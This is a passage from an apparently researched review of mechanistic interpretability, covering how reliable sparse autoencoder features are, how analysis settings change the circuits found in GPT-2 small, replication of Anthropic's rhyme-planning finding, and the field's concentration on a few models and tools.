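| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

It may seem odd that random directions can explain any variance at all, but a short calculation shows that they must. Each SAE has 73,728 latents, and an activation has 2,304 numbers. The cosines between one activation and that many random directions are scattered around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√2304, or about 0.02. The best 160 have an average cosine of about 0.066. Each is a poor match, but their squares add up to A ≈ 0.70. If the remainder of each direction is unrelated noise, the best weighted sum of the 160 captures

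A / (1 + A) ≈ 0.41

of the activation's squared length. Korznikov and colleagues measured 0.43 for uniformly random directions. (The 0.57 in the table is for random directions drawn to have the same overall spread as real activations.) The calculation works for any list of 2,304 numbers, so this much reconstruction is evidence only of a large dictionary.

Having many latents also raises probing scores. For each concept, the test picks the most predictive latent out of tens of thousands. Some random latents will correlate with the concept because the activations come from a trained model that represents it. Measured from the 0.5 that guessing scores, the frozen decoder achieved almost nine tenths of the trained SAE's improvement.

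The interpretability result is weaker evidence than it looks. The score depends on when a latent is active, which the encoder could learn in both decoder baselines. A latent can therefore detect a real concept even if its decoder direction is nearly random. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder, only about 30 per cent of the latents scored above 0.7.

The soft-frozen decoder is also only partly random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction that the SAE has learned (0.8² + 0.6² = 1), which is about 30 times the typical alignment by chance. Korznikov and colleagues tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which still permits a cosine of 0.31 with a learned direction, and the causal editing score fell only to 0.68. They suspect that SAEs learn mostly through small adjustments to their random starting directions. One SAE reached an explained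 variance of 0.80 after 5 per cent of its training, when most of its directions had barely moved, and finished at 0.86.

Causal editing worked at layer 12, but at layer 19 of the same model every score, including the trained SAE's, was between 0.49 and 0.52. The score averages how well an edit makes the intended change and how well it preserves everything else, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. We can therefore learn little about either dictionary from their close match at layer 19.

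Trained SAEs beat the frozen versions more often than the word "match" suggests. They did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". We can learn little from a high score on one of these measures alone, but a clear lead over the frozen versions would be evidence that training found something.

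### A different random seed

If an SAE recovered a fixed set of features from a model, training it again should produce the same set. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed that sets the starting weights. They paired each latent in one SAE with a counterpart in the other, choosing the pairs to maximize average similarity. A latent counted as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched the same counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

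The SAEs shared 42 per cent of their latents on Pythia-160M but only 30 per cent on Llama 3 8B. Even across nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35 per cent of each SAE's latents appeared in none of the others. Some of these latents had good descriptions. One, which scored 0.87, was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its nearest counterpart had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments of longer words.

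Overlap fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. Older ReLU SAEs were more stable than TopK ones, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had found more than 90 per cent of latents in common. But only TopK recovered the planted features, so neither design is simply more faithful.

Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. Another group had used these SAEs to match latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, and Paulo and Belrose think its positive results probably depend on the shared seed. Two Gemma Scope dictionaries may therefore agree more than SAEs started from different seeds would.

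*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, June 2026) gave a more reassuring account. It estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in another training run. Stable latents accounted for most of the SAE's ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable ones contributed little and responded mainly to rare details of spelling or wording. As a group, though, unstable latents from different runs occupied much the same region of activation space. That region belongs to the model, but how the SAE divides it depends on the seed, much as two different pairs of directions describe the activation (3, 1) equally well.

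Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled distinct latents from several runs, which gave a more stable SAE that explained as much variance. Good performance does not guarantee stability, as *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns in its subtitle.

### Where one latent ends

Sometimes a concept clearly belongs to the model, but the latent for it unexpectedly misses some cases. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied a Gemma Scope latent that seemed to detect words beginning with S. It was active on most such words but not on "short", although the model could spell "short" and a probe could recover its first letter from the activation. A separate latent for the word "short" was active instead.

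To find out which latent carried the information, they asked the model for the word's first letter and removed one latent at a time. Removing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the answer. When they took the "starts with S" direction out of that latent before removing it, the effect disappeared. So the "short" latent had absorbed part of the more general concept.

Absorption can lower the SAE's training loss. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length one, and the activation is their sum. Two latents, one for each direction, reconstruct it exactly with values of 1, for a sparsity penalty of 2. A single latent that points halfway between the directions also reconstructs it exactly, with a value of √2, so the penalty is only about 1.41. Because "short" always starts with S, the SAE can use the combined latent whenever "short" appears and leave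 the general "starts with S" latent off. In an artificial test with four known features, SAEs recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only together with another.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model SAEs they tested, and changing the size or sparsity didn't eliminate it. Absorption matters most when someone uses a latent as a detector. For example, a latent for deceptive text could miss a kind of deception that has its own latent.

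The number of latents also affects what counts as a feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) inserted latents from large GPT-2 SAEs into smaller ones, one at a time. Some latents improved the reconstruction because they added information the smaller SAE lacked, while others made it worse because they repeated what the smaller SAE already represented.

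Training a larger dictionary to capture features that a smaller one misses often produces latents that combine concepts. For example, an SAE can represent three colours and three shapes with six latents, one for each colour and shape, so a blue square activates two. With nine latents, it can give each combination its own latent, so only one is active at a time. The training loss favours this even if the model treats colour and shape separately. To split such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. It broke a latent for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

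Leask and colleagues found that no dictionary size gave a complete list of indivisible features, so they recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Their group included Neel Nanda, as well as Joseph Bloom and Curt Tigges, who helped write SAELens. Bloom also worked on the absorption study with Chanin, another SAELens developer. Some of the clearest evidence against treating latents as ready-made features comes from people who build the tools.

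### Latents that vanish under paraphrase

A feature that represents a meaning should stay active when somebody rewords the text. Huang, Jiang and colleagues tested this with TopK SAEs on GPT-2 in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (September 2026). Common latents almost always stayed active, but rare ones often did not. Raising k, the number of latents that may be active at once, from 32 to 128 lowered the share of rare latents that stayed active after a paraphrase from about 65 to 50 per cent, while changing the dictionary's size made little difference. In the largest dictionary, the same increase in k reduced the reconstruction error by about a third.

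A latent ranked just above the cut-off at position k can disappear after a tiny change. In one case, with the cut-off at 128, the latent in position 128 fell to 155 when the sentence was reworded. At that cut-off, the latents ranked closest to it dropped out about 94 per cent of the time, while those ranked farthest above it dropped out less than 1 per cent of the time. The model's representation may have hardly changed when such a latent disappears.

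Huang and colleagues added a term to the training loss that penalises these changes in ranking. On new sentences, this raised the survival of rare latents from 46.7 to 55.5 per cent without much effect on reconstruction, but it made no real difference on Gemma 2 9B. The researchers averaged activations over all the tokens in a text, so the results may not hold when latents are studied one token at a time, as most people do. Some latents also should not survive, because a latent that represents a particular word ought to switch off when a paraphrase removes that word.

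### What the top examples leave out

Researchers usually begin interpreting a latent by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. This practice was already risky before SAEs. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. Among questions from Quora, the top sentences were about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from novels described characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each set on its own would have supported a confident label for the neuron.

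The researchers then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set had been chosen. Two people both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for neurons, 82 per cent of the sets for random directions and only 14 per cent of the random sets. BERT places similar sentences near one another, so the sentences farthest along any direction tend to be neighbours with something in common, and a real pattern in them is little evidence about the neuron. The pattern changes with the source because each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's representation space.

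Neuronpedia still presents latents through the passages that activate them most strongly. Automated scoring is a partial remedy. Korznikov and colleagues based each description on up to 15 of these top passages, but tested it on 50 passages that activated the latent to varying degrees and 50 random passages that did not activate it. This test can expose a description that fits only the strongest activations.

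It is much less likely to expose absorption, because "short" may never appear in the 50 inactive passages. Top examples can't reveal the gap at all, since they show only where the latent is active. To find the words it misses, researchers have to start from the description and search for cases that should activate the latent. Using several kinds of text, as Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend, would also help catch labels that hold in only one of them.

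### A test for a single latent

None of this shows that latents in general are false. Chanin and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that the "short" latent contained information the model used to answer, even though its label was incomplete. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, found similarly mixed results on the IOI task. They built a dictionary by hand for the two names and their order, checked that it explained and controlled GPT-2's behaviour, and compared SAEs against it. The SAEs found interpretable features for the task but controlled the model less well than the hand-built dictionary. When two properties mattered, an SAE sometimes learned only the one with the slightly larger effect on the activation.

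Makelov and colleagues ask whether a feature's effect on the model agrees with its description. For a single latent, this is the test that matters most, provided that the researcher picks the inputs by the description and not by where the latent is active. A researcher studying the "starts with S" latent would collect new S-words, including some on which it is silent, and ask the model for their first letters. The measure could be the one Chanin and colleagues used:

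m = logit of the right letter − average logit of the other 25

If the model uses the latent, removing it should lower m on S-words, and adding it to "dog" should push the model towards answering S. Both tests are useful because removing the latent may have little effect if the network has a second path to the answer. A random direction of the same size should have much less effect, and the latent's effect should disappear when the researcher removes the "starts with S" direction from it.

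If the description predicts the latent's activity but neither intervention affects the answer, the latent may only record something about the text. Finding a similar latent in a random network would strengthen that suspicion but not confirm it, because a trained model can use information that an untrained one only passes along. If the interventions work, the researcher should repeat them with SAEs of other seeds and sizes, because exceptions that change from one SAE to the next come from the method.

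The Gemma Scope latent would probably pass a test for the first letter on most words that start with S but fail on "short", where another latent represents that letter. The model does use a word's first letter, but this latent doesn't capture it in every case.

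## How far do analysis settings decide which circuit is found?

To find a circuit, a researcher has to choose how to disable parts of the model, what to measure and how many connections to keep. For the IOI task in GPT-2 small, different reasonable choices lead to circuits that share few connections and to different conclusions about which parts of the model perform the task. Some of this disagreement comes from unstable methods, and some arises because researchers who choose different settings are asking different questions.

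### Fifteen thousand analyses of one task

Ajay Pravin Mahale's *Explanation Multiplicity* (August 2026) asked whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would write the same report. The EU's AI Act requires companies to document the general logic of high-risk AI systems, and a circuit could serve as evidence only if a second analyst would reach a compatible conclusion.

Mahale varied seven choices in AutoCircuit, a library for finding and testing circuits. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale registered the plan before the main run, with abstracts drafted for either outcome. An error in the library's code crashed all 220 runs of one of its seven search objectives. Mahale did not fix the error because the library was part of what the study tested. This left 15,840 specifications, or complete sets of choices, of which 7,561 produced a result. In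 the other 8,279, no circuit met the threshold.

A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short claim about where the behaviour mainly happens (early, middle or late layers) and how many components take part. The flip rate is the probability that two specifications drawn at random lead to different claims:

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Here N is the number of specifications and n_c is the number that lead to claim c. Suppose that of ten specifications, five lead to one claim, three to a second and two to a third. Of the 90 ordered pairs of specifications, 20 + 6 + 2 = 28 lead to the same claim, so F = 1 − 28/90, or about 0.69.

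Mahale's flip rate was 73.2 per cent. The most common claim, which came from 41 per cent of specifications, was that many components in the early layers do the task. The second most common, from 28 per cent, was that a few components in the late layers do it. The median pair of circuits shared 4 per cent of their edges (connections between components), which is low but well above the 0.3 per cent expected from random circuits of typical size.

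Agreeing on one setting would not help much:

| Choice that everyone makes the same way | Options | Remaining flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | 4 | 59.4% |
| Ablation method | 7 | 70.1% |
| Search objective | 6 | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 3 | 70.7% |
| Source of corrupted prompts | 4 | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random sample of prompts | 5 | 73.1% |

Each figure measures the effect of standardising one choice while the other six still vary. A choice near the bottom of the table could still have a large effect when the other six are fixed.

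Much of the disagreement comes from circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 of the model's 32,491 edges. Among circuits of equal size, the flip rate was only 0.27, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same size, so the search does find something about the model. The 0.27 is an average across sizes; circuits with 5,000 or more edges all led to the same claim, but at every smaller size, 34 to 58 per cent of pairs disagreed.

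Neither the smallest nor the largest circuits explain much. About a third of the circuits had just ten edges, and the smallest were right on about 51 per cent of prompts, roughly the same as picking one of the two names at random. A random circuit with thousands of edges also leads to the same claim every time, because it touches every attention head and MLP. Mahale's counts imply that circuits of this size supplied most of the claims about early layers, and the ten-edge circuits probably supplied most of those about late layers. The two claims may also be less contradictory than Mahale suggests, since the Redwood researchers' circuit works in stages and an analysis could pick out either an early or a late one.

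Even when Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the layers differed in 27.1 per cent of pairs, so size does not explain all of the variation. The study covers one model and one task, and Mahale had registered a replication on Pythia-160m but not yet run it. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) suggests that the instability is not limited to this case. Across three tasks and three architectures, small changes to the prompts or settings of a similar search method often produced substantially different circuits.

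### What a faithfulness score measures

A circuit can also pass or fail depending on how researchers test it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the Redwood circuit with their own tool, AutoCircuit. The original test replaced the heads outside the circuit with their average activations on other prompts, and the circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's logit difference. Under other reasonable procedures, the score rose above 100 per cent or fell below zero. A score below zero would mean that the circuit gives the wrong name a higher logit than the right one. The score depended, for example, on whether they replaced whole heads or single edges, and on whether they did so at every token position. Miller and colleagues also compared the procedures of seven earlier studies and found no two alike.

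Even the order of averaging and dividing changes a circuit's score. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.25, or 89 per cent. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 200, which average 138 per cent. The Redwood researchers used the first method, and the second gave their circuit substantially higher scores.

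To find out which procedure is right, Miller and colleagues tested small transformers whose mechanism is known because a program called Tracr compiles them from short code. One of these models reports what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. An edge from its input to an attention head carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every text of a given length. Setting the edge to zero destroys this information and breaks the model, so the edge belongs in the circuit. Replacing the edge's value with the one from another text of the same length changes nothing, so by that test it doesn't belong.

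Earlier researchers had searched for circuits by the second method but checked the results against the circuit implied by the first, so all three of their search programs seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues instead checked the results against the circuit implied by the second method, all three programs could recover it perfectly.

For IOI, too, zeroing activations includes the components that signal that a name is due, while replacing activations with their average over similar prompts leaves those components out. Two analysts could therefore publish different circuits for "the IOI task" and both be right, because they asked different questions. This doesn't justify every difference, though. Averaging percentages in a different order, for instance, doesn't change the scientific question.

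### When a part does more than the whole

Patching can replace an entire activation or only its value along one direction. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that patching along one direction can produce an effect that patching the whole activation does not. They patched the MLP in layer 8 of GPT-2 small between IOI prompts that gave the two names in opposite orders. Replacing the MLP's whole activation failed to shift the model towards the other name, but replacing it only along a single direction, trained to have the largest possible effect, reduced the logit difference by 46.7 per cent.

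Their smallest example shows how this can happen. A network takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs

0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The first hidden value, h₁, varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second, h₂, could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third carries the input to the output. Patching from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch uses the variation in h₁ to switch on h₂, so the direction seems to carry the input even though h₂ does nothing in a normal run.

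To check for this in GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the MLP direction that can't affect the MLP's output. The direction's effect fell from 46.7 to 13.5 per cent. A direction trained on the residual stream at the same layer passed the check, with its effect falling only from 140.7 to 127.5 per cent.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They calculate that h₃, the direction that plainly carries the signal, fails the same check in the small network, because patching along the trimmed h₃ gives an output of only 1.8. They get this figure because they leave the trimmed direction at its shorter length. After rescaling to length one, which Makelov and colleagues did in their code, the output is 5 for both h₃ and the misleading direction. The check therefore doesn't distinguish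 the two directions in this network, which supports the reply's broader point but not its calculation. Makelov and colleagues had already noted that the distinction is artificial in so simple a network.

The reply's objection to the metric, logit difference, is stronger. A logit difference can halve when the probability of the right name drops only from 0.505 to 0.5025, which leaves the model's answer unchanged. Patching the MLP direction changed the answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to one signal, so a single component that reliably moves the model halfway is important. Wu and colleagues got almost the same numbers when they repeated the experiment. So whether this MLP appears to help with the task depends on how finely a researcher patches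 and which of two defensible metrics they report.

### Settings that nobody reports

Readers can discount for an analyst's choices only if they know about them. 

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to rerun the code behind 30 pieces of interpretability research and compare the results with the written reports. AI agents had produced 20 of them, and the other ten were code repositories by human researchers. More than 90 per cent had at least one reproducibility failure, most often code that did not run properly. The agent caught 67 of the 87 problems that human experts found, plus 51 that the experts had missed.

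One of the missed problems was an undisclosed setting. An AI-written study of how a model predicts acronyms reported a correlation of 0.66 for its circuit. A rerun on the full data gave 0.72, because the original code had used only the first 20 examples without mentioning it. This shortcut lowered the correlation, but it could have raised it instead. Another AI-written report concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" an IOI circuit, even though the circuit had kept −4.2 per cent of the model's performance.

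The 90 per cent figure is not an error rate for published papers, because two thirds of the sample was AI-written, a check counted as failed if it failed in any of three runs, and some failures were as minor as a missing bracket in a notebook. Only one expert, one of the paper's own authors, reviewed each piece. The audit does show how much a reader misses without running the code. When the agent could not run anything, its agreement with the experts fell from above 80 per cent to about 45 per cent on average.

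A finding can hold up in such a rerun and still apply less widely than it first seemed to. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated a study of what happens when a prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned, such as who developed the iPhone. The original paper said that the model completes its prompts correctly when the contradiction is removed, but GPT-2 small did so for only 5,179 of 10,000. With properly filtered prompts, the main results held on both original models, including the finding that a few attention heads largely determine which answer the model gives. On Llama 3.1 8B, the heads were much less specialised. Changing the heads' attention also had little effect on topics that were rare in the original data.

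### Does a model plan its rhymes?

In 2025, Anthropic reported that its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes in advance. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model ended the next line with "rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the newline between the two lines. Suppressing these latents and adding one for "green" changed the ending, but only when the researchers did so at the newline. In a separate test on 25 poems, adding a latent for a chosen word made the model end its line with that word 70 per cent of the time.

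Outsiders can't repeat this experiment, because Anthropic has not released the model or the transcoder. Jacopin, whose coding errors came up earlier, instead tried the intervention on four open models with six open cross-layer transcoders. In seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, it never worked at the newline. It raised the probability of the injected word only at or next to the end of the prompt, just before the rhyme was due, and by wildly different amounts. Five of the seven combinations show the range:

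| Model | Transcoder | Highest probability of injected word | Increase over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | mntss, 524,000 latents | 0.85 | 806,260 times |
| Gemma 2 2B | mntss, 426,000 latents | 0.48 | 9,974,880 times |
| Qwen3-0.6B | BlueLightAI, 16,000 per layer | 0.009 | 33,860 times |
| Qwen3-0.6B | BlueLightAI, 20,000 per layer | 0.0000015 | 5.4 times |
| Qwen3-1.7B | BlueLightAI, 20,000 per layer | 0.0000008 | 3.8 times |

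Jacopin attributes this spread of six orders of magnitude to the transcoders. But the transcoders for Gemma and Llama came from one developer and those for the Qwen models came from another, so the model changed along with the tool. The two rows for Qwen3-0.6B make a cleaner comparison because they use the same model and rhyme, and their values differ by a factor of about 6,000.

The choice of latent mattered about as much. In the third row, Jacopin injected the latent closest to the target word. Injecting the top latent for the whole rhyme group instead gave an increase of only 3.5 times, though the group's latent worked better on another rhyme. In a comparison of transcoder types on Llama, one way of ranking latents made the cross-layer transcoder look useless, and a corrected ranking raised its effect to about 0.9.

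Jacopin also searched for latents differently from Anthropic. Anthropic's researchers started from a finished line and traced back to the latents that had influenced it. Jacopin had no tool for this with the open transcoders and started instead from the words each latent promotes. That search favours latents that make the model say a word immediately, and could miss a plan stored in another form. Jacopin concludes that the two searches lead to different conclusions from the same kind of intervention, although nobody in this study ran both on the same model.

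In Anthropic's experiment the model still had a whole line to write, so Jacopin repeated the test with prompts that stopped at the newline. On Gemma, injecting "around" at the newline made "around" the first word of 703 out of 720 lines. By the scoring rule Jacopin had registered, the number of lines rhyming with "around" rose from 21 to 38, which would be weak evidence of planning, but these counts included lines that ended by repeating "around". Without those lines, the number rose from 17 to 23, which could easily be chance.

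The last experiment used no transcoder. Jacopin gave Gemma 2 2B pairs of poems that were identical up to the newline except for the final word of the third line, which set a different rhyme. Replacing the newline's residual stream at every layer with the other poem's switched the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch. The test could have detected a true rate of about 1.4 per cent, so it would have detected a plan at the newline that usually controls the rhyme. A bad transcoder dictionary therefore can't explain why no such plan was found, at least in this model.

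Jacopin's models have at most 2.6 billion parameters, and Jacopin estimates that they are a hundred to a thousand times smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku. Jacopin therefore describes the plan as "not recovered" and does not claim to have refuted Anthropic's result.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026), a study of Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, also supports this caution. It counts a model as planning only if the model represents a later word, and this representation both causes the word and shapes the text leading up to it. For example, a model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" must already represent "accountant" to choose "an" over "a". The two smallest models always chose "a", and only the largest reliably chose "an" when it was needed. Silencing the latents for the planned word made correct uses of "an" less likely.

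Rhyming couplets gave a weaker result. In the two largest models, changing the rhyme latents at the end of the first line often changed the rhyme of the second, but the words in between did not prepare for the new rhyme any better than the original words did. The larger models seem to generate most of the second line before retrieving the rhyme from the end of the first. If Gemma 2 2B does something similar, replacing only the newline would not change the rhyme, as Jacopin found.

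Models may also differ in where they store the rhyme. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that researchers could steer the rhyme at the newline in Gemma 2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), probes for the coming rhyme did better at the newline than at the next position, and in Gemma 3 the advantage grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, only the largest model had a clear advantage. These results come only from probes, but they are consistent with Anthropic and Jacopin both being right about the models they tested.

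### A fragile method or several mechanisms?

When two analyses find different circuits, the search may be unstable, or the model may have more than one way of doing the task, as Méloux and colleagues' XOR networks did. To tell which, researchers can start by repeating one analysis with the same settings on a new sample of prompts. When Makou and colleagues did this, 16 to 46 per cent of edges appeared in only one sample, and such edges are poor evidence for a second mechanism.

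*CIRCUS* (2026) extends the idea to analysis settings by sorting edges into core, contingent and noise according to how often they survive changes in those settings. This works well for finding a dependable core but less well for recognising a second mechanism, because the edges of a real alternative path might appear under only half the settings and so be classed as contingent.

The next step is to run each circuit by itself on new prompts and compare the answers prompt by prompt. Mahale's circuits agreed on 60 per cent of prompts, which is almost exactly what one would expect if equally accurate circuits got unrelated sets of prompts right. Mahale takes this as evidence that the circuits are not one mechanism under different descriptions, but it is not good evidence for several mechanisms, since many of the circuits did little better than guessing. The test also has to remove every edge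 outside the circuit. Makou and colleagues found that a coarser test, which works on whole components, overstated circuits' accuracy by 0.22 to 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose that circuit A lies mostly in early layers and circuit B mostly in late ones. Disabling them separately and together would distinguish the main possibilities:

| What is true of the model | A alone does the task | B alone does the task | Task survives without A | Task survives without B |
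|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B are parallel mechanisms | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A and B are steps in one mechanism | No | No | No | No |
| A is the mechanism and B is an artifact | Yes | No | No | Yes |

If the two mechanisms are parallel and there is no third, the model should fail the task when both are disabled. However, some components are inactive until another component fails, and then perform its function. The model could still perform the task without A because B is such a backup, so researchers would also have to check that B contributes in an ordinary run. They should repeat the whole test with several ablation methods and with random circuits of the same size. If the pattern changes with the ablation method, they have learned more about the method than about the model, unless they can explain how each method tests a different question.

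The obvious experiment for rhymes is to run Jacopin's newline patch on Gemma 2 9B, where steering at the newline reportedly works. The patch needs no transcoder and no choice of latent or strength. If the same procedure that failed in the 2B model switched the rhyme in the 9B model, the difference in results would very probably come from the models.

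## Has the supply of tools narrowed what is studied?

Much of the evidence about circuits comes from one task, IOI, in one model, GPT-2 small. Mahale, Miller and colleagues, and Makelov and colleagues all studied this combination. Wider counts also show research concentrating on a few models and tasks. Ready-made tools probably contribute to this, but nobody has separated their effect from the effects of other causes, such as the cost of computing.

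### Counts of models and tasks

The most careful count of what is studied comes from linguistics. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles that tested transformers on syntax, and recorded 3,074 results. BERT accounted for 30 per cent of the results, and BERT and its variants together for 58 per cent. The four most studied models (BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and mBERT) accounted for 62 per cent. Sixty-nine per cent of the articles studied only English.

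The articles also cluster on topics that are easy to study with existing language-processing tools, such as parts of speech, word order and subject-verb agreement. Few cover phenomena that involve both grammar and meaning, such as which noun a pronoun can refer to. This can distort the overall picture, because the well-studied topics include some of the things models do best. On BLiMP, an English test that pairs a grammatical sentence with a nearly identical ungrammatical one, median accuracy was above 85 per cent for every kind of agreement but below 75 per cent for most phenomena that involve meaning. The contrast was less clear in results from outside BLiMP.

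The review covers only syntax, stops at July 2025 and leaves out blog posts, where much of the early mechanistic work appeared, so it does not represent all interpretability research. It also pools all the years since transformers came into use. Over that time, the articles have shifted from mostly studying BERT-type models to mostly studying models that predict the next word, so the 58 per cent overstates how much people study BERT today.

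Methods were much more varied than models. Graichen and colleagues counted more than 80 methods in the 140 articles they classed as mechanistic. They also complain that 81 per cent of the work observed models without intervening on them. Hook libraries make interventions easy, so if they determined what researchers do, one might expect most of the work to include interventions. But many of the articles are older than the libraries or study BERT, whereas TransformerLens still describes itself as a library for "GPT-2 Style language models".

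Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues looked at interpretability more broadly, examining 184 papers from a 2024 survey and noting the largest open model in each. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6 per cent used models that scored below 40 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing scores 25 per cent. Much better open models were available by then. The count ends before Gemma Scope came out, and there seems to be no comparable count for mechanistic work since.

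More recent evidence is patchier. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) observes that many mechanistic studies examine the prediction of a single token, although people use language models to write whole passages. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026) uses four standard circuit tasks. Three are in GPT-2 small: IOI, completing acronyms, and choosing a year later than one already mentioned. The fourth, predicting argument names in the documentation of Python functions, is in a four-layer model. Bai and colleagues included all four among the replication tasks they gave to AI agents, so people are now using these tasks to judge automated research too.

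Some interpretability research does not use the shared tools for model internals. For example, anyone can read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, without a hook library or an SAE. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) classified 276 papers that make interpretability a central goal. Twenty treated the chain of thought as the explanation itself, and 81 used it as one part of their method.

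Download figures are a poor guide to how many people use a tool. According to DepScope's *transformer_lens* (2026), people and automated systems downloaded TransformerLens 19,775 times in a week in April 2026. DepScope's *sae-lens* (2026) gives 18,241 for SAELens about two weeks later. These figures overlap because installing SAELens also installs TransformerLens if it is missing. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* calls such counts "highly inaccurate", partly because copies of the package index can raise or lower them. An older snapshot, Ecosyste.ms' *pypi.org "sparse-autoencoders" keyword*, shows how misleading they can be. SAELens had about 87 times as many monthly downloads as dictionary_learning (16,800 against 194) but a similar number of GitHub stars (313 against 253).

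A count of dependent projects is somewhat more informative. A commenter on Manifund, a crowdfunding site, reported that more than 500 public code repositories relied on TransformerLens, including some from Meta, Redwood Research and Apollo Research. That is wide use for such a small field, but we can't tell from the count what these groups would have studied without the library.

### Why the same models keep coming back

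An obvious reason to study small models is that large ones are hard to run. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of GPU memory, according to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, so researchers have to spread it over many devices before they can run any experiment. The team suspects that such engineering problems account for part of the gap it found, though it built NDIF to solve them and so has an interest in this explanation. These problems explain why people choose small models, but not why they choose GPT-2 small, which dates from 2019. Qwen3-0.6B has about five times as many parameters and still runs on an ordinary laptop.

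Early availability also affects which models researchers study. Graichen and colleagues attribute the focus on BERT to its early release, good performance and suitability for many different questions. TransformerLens can't have caused this focus, because it came out four years after BERT.

Researchers probably use GPT-2 small mainly because it makes results easier to compare, which is the reason Mahale gives for using it. Someone who tests a new circuit-finding method on IOI can compare the result with a circuit many others have examined. Sharkey and colleagues liken this practice to biologists' use of fruit flies and mice, which lets biologists check results against earlier work, but warn that a poor choice of standard model could misdirect the field.

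*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) defends its use of GPT-2 small with the same comparison to mice. The study tests whether models learn artificial languages that break the rules of human ones. A small model is a good choice for this because a much larger one might simply memorise the languages, and the experiment would then reveal little about which are easier to learn. The paper also argues that experiments on GPT-2 small transfer easily to most language models, but Dotsinski and colleagues' results on Llama 3.1 8B make this doubtful.

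The strongest evidence that the tools themselves limited researchers comes from TransformerLens. Larson admits that before version 3.0, "new model support lagged behind the field" and requests for particular models kept accumulating. Neel Nanda, who helped fund the new version, wrote on Manifund that he often heard complaints about this. So some researchers wanted to study a model and could not load it in their usual library. We don't know how many of them chose another model and how many switched to NNsight or wrote their own hooks.

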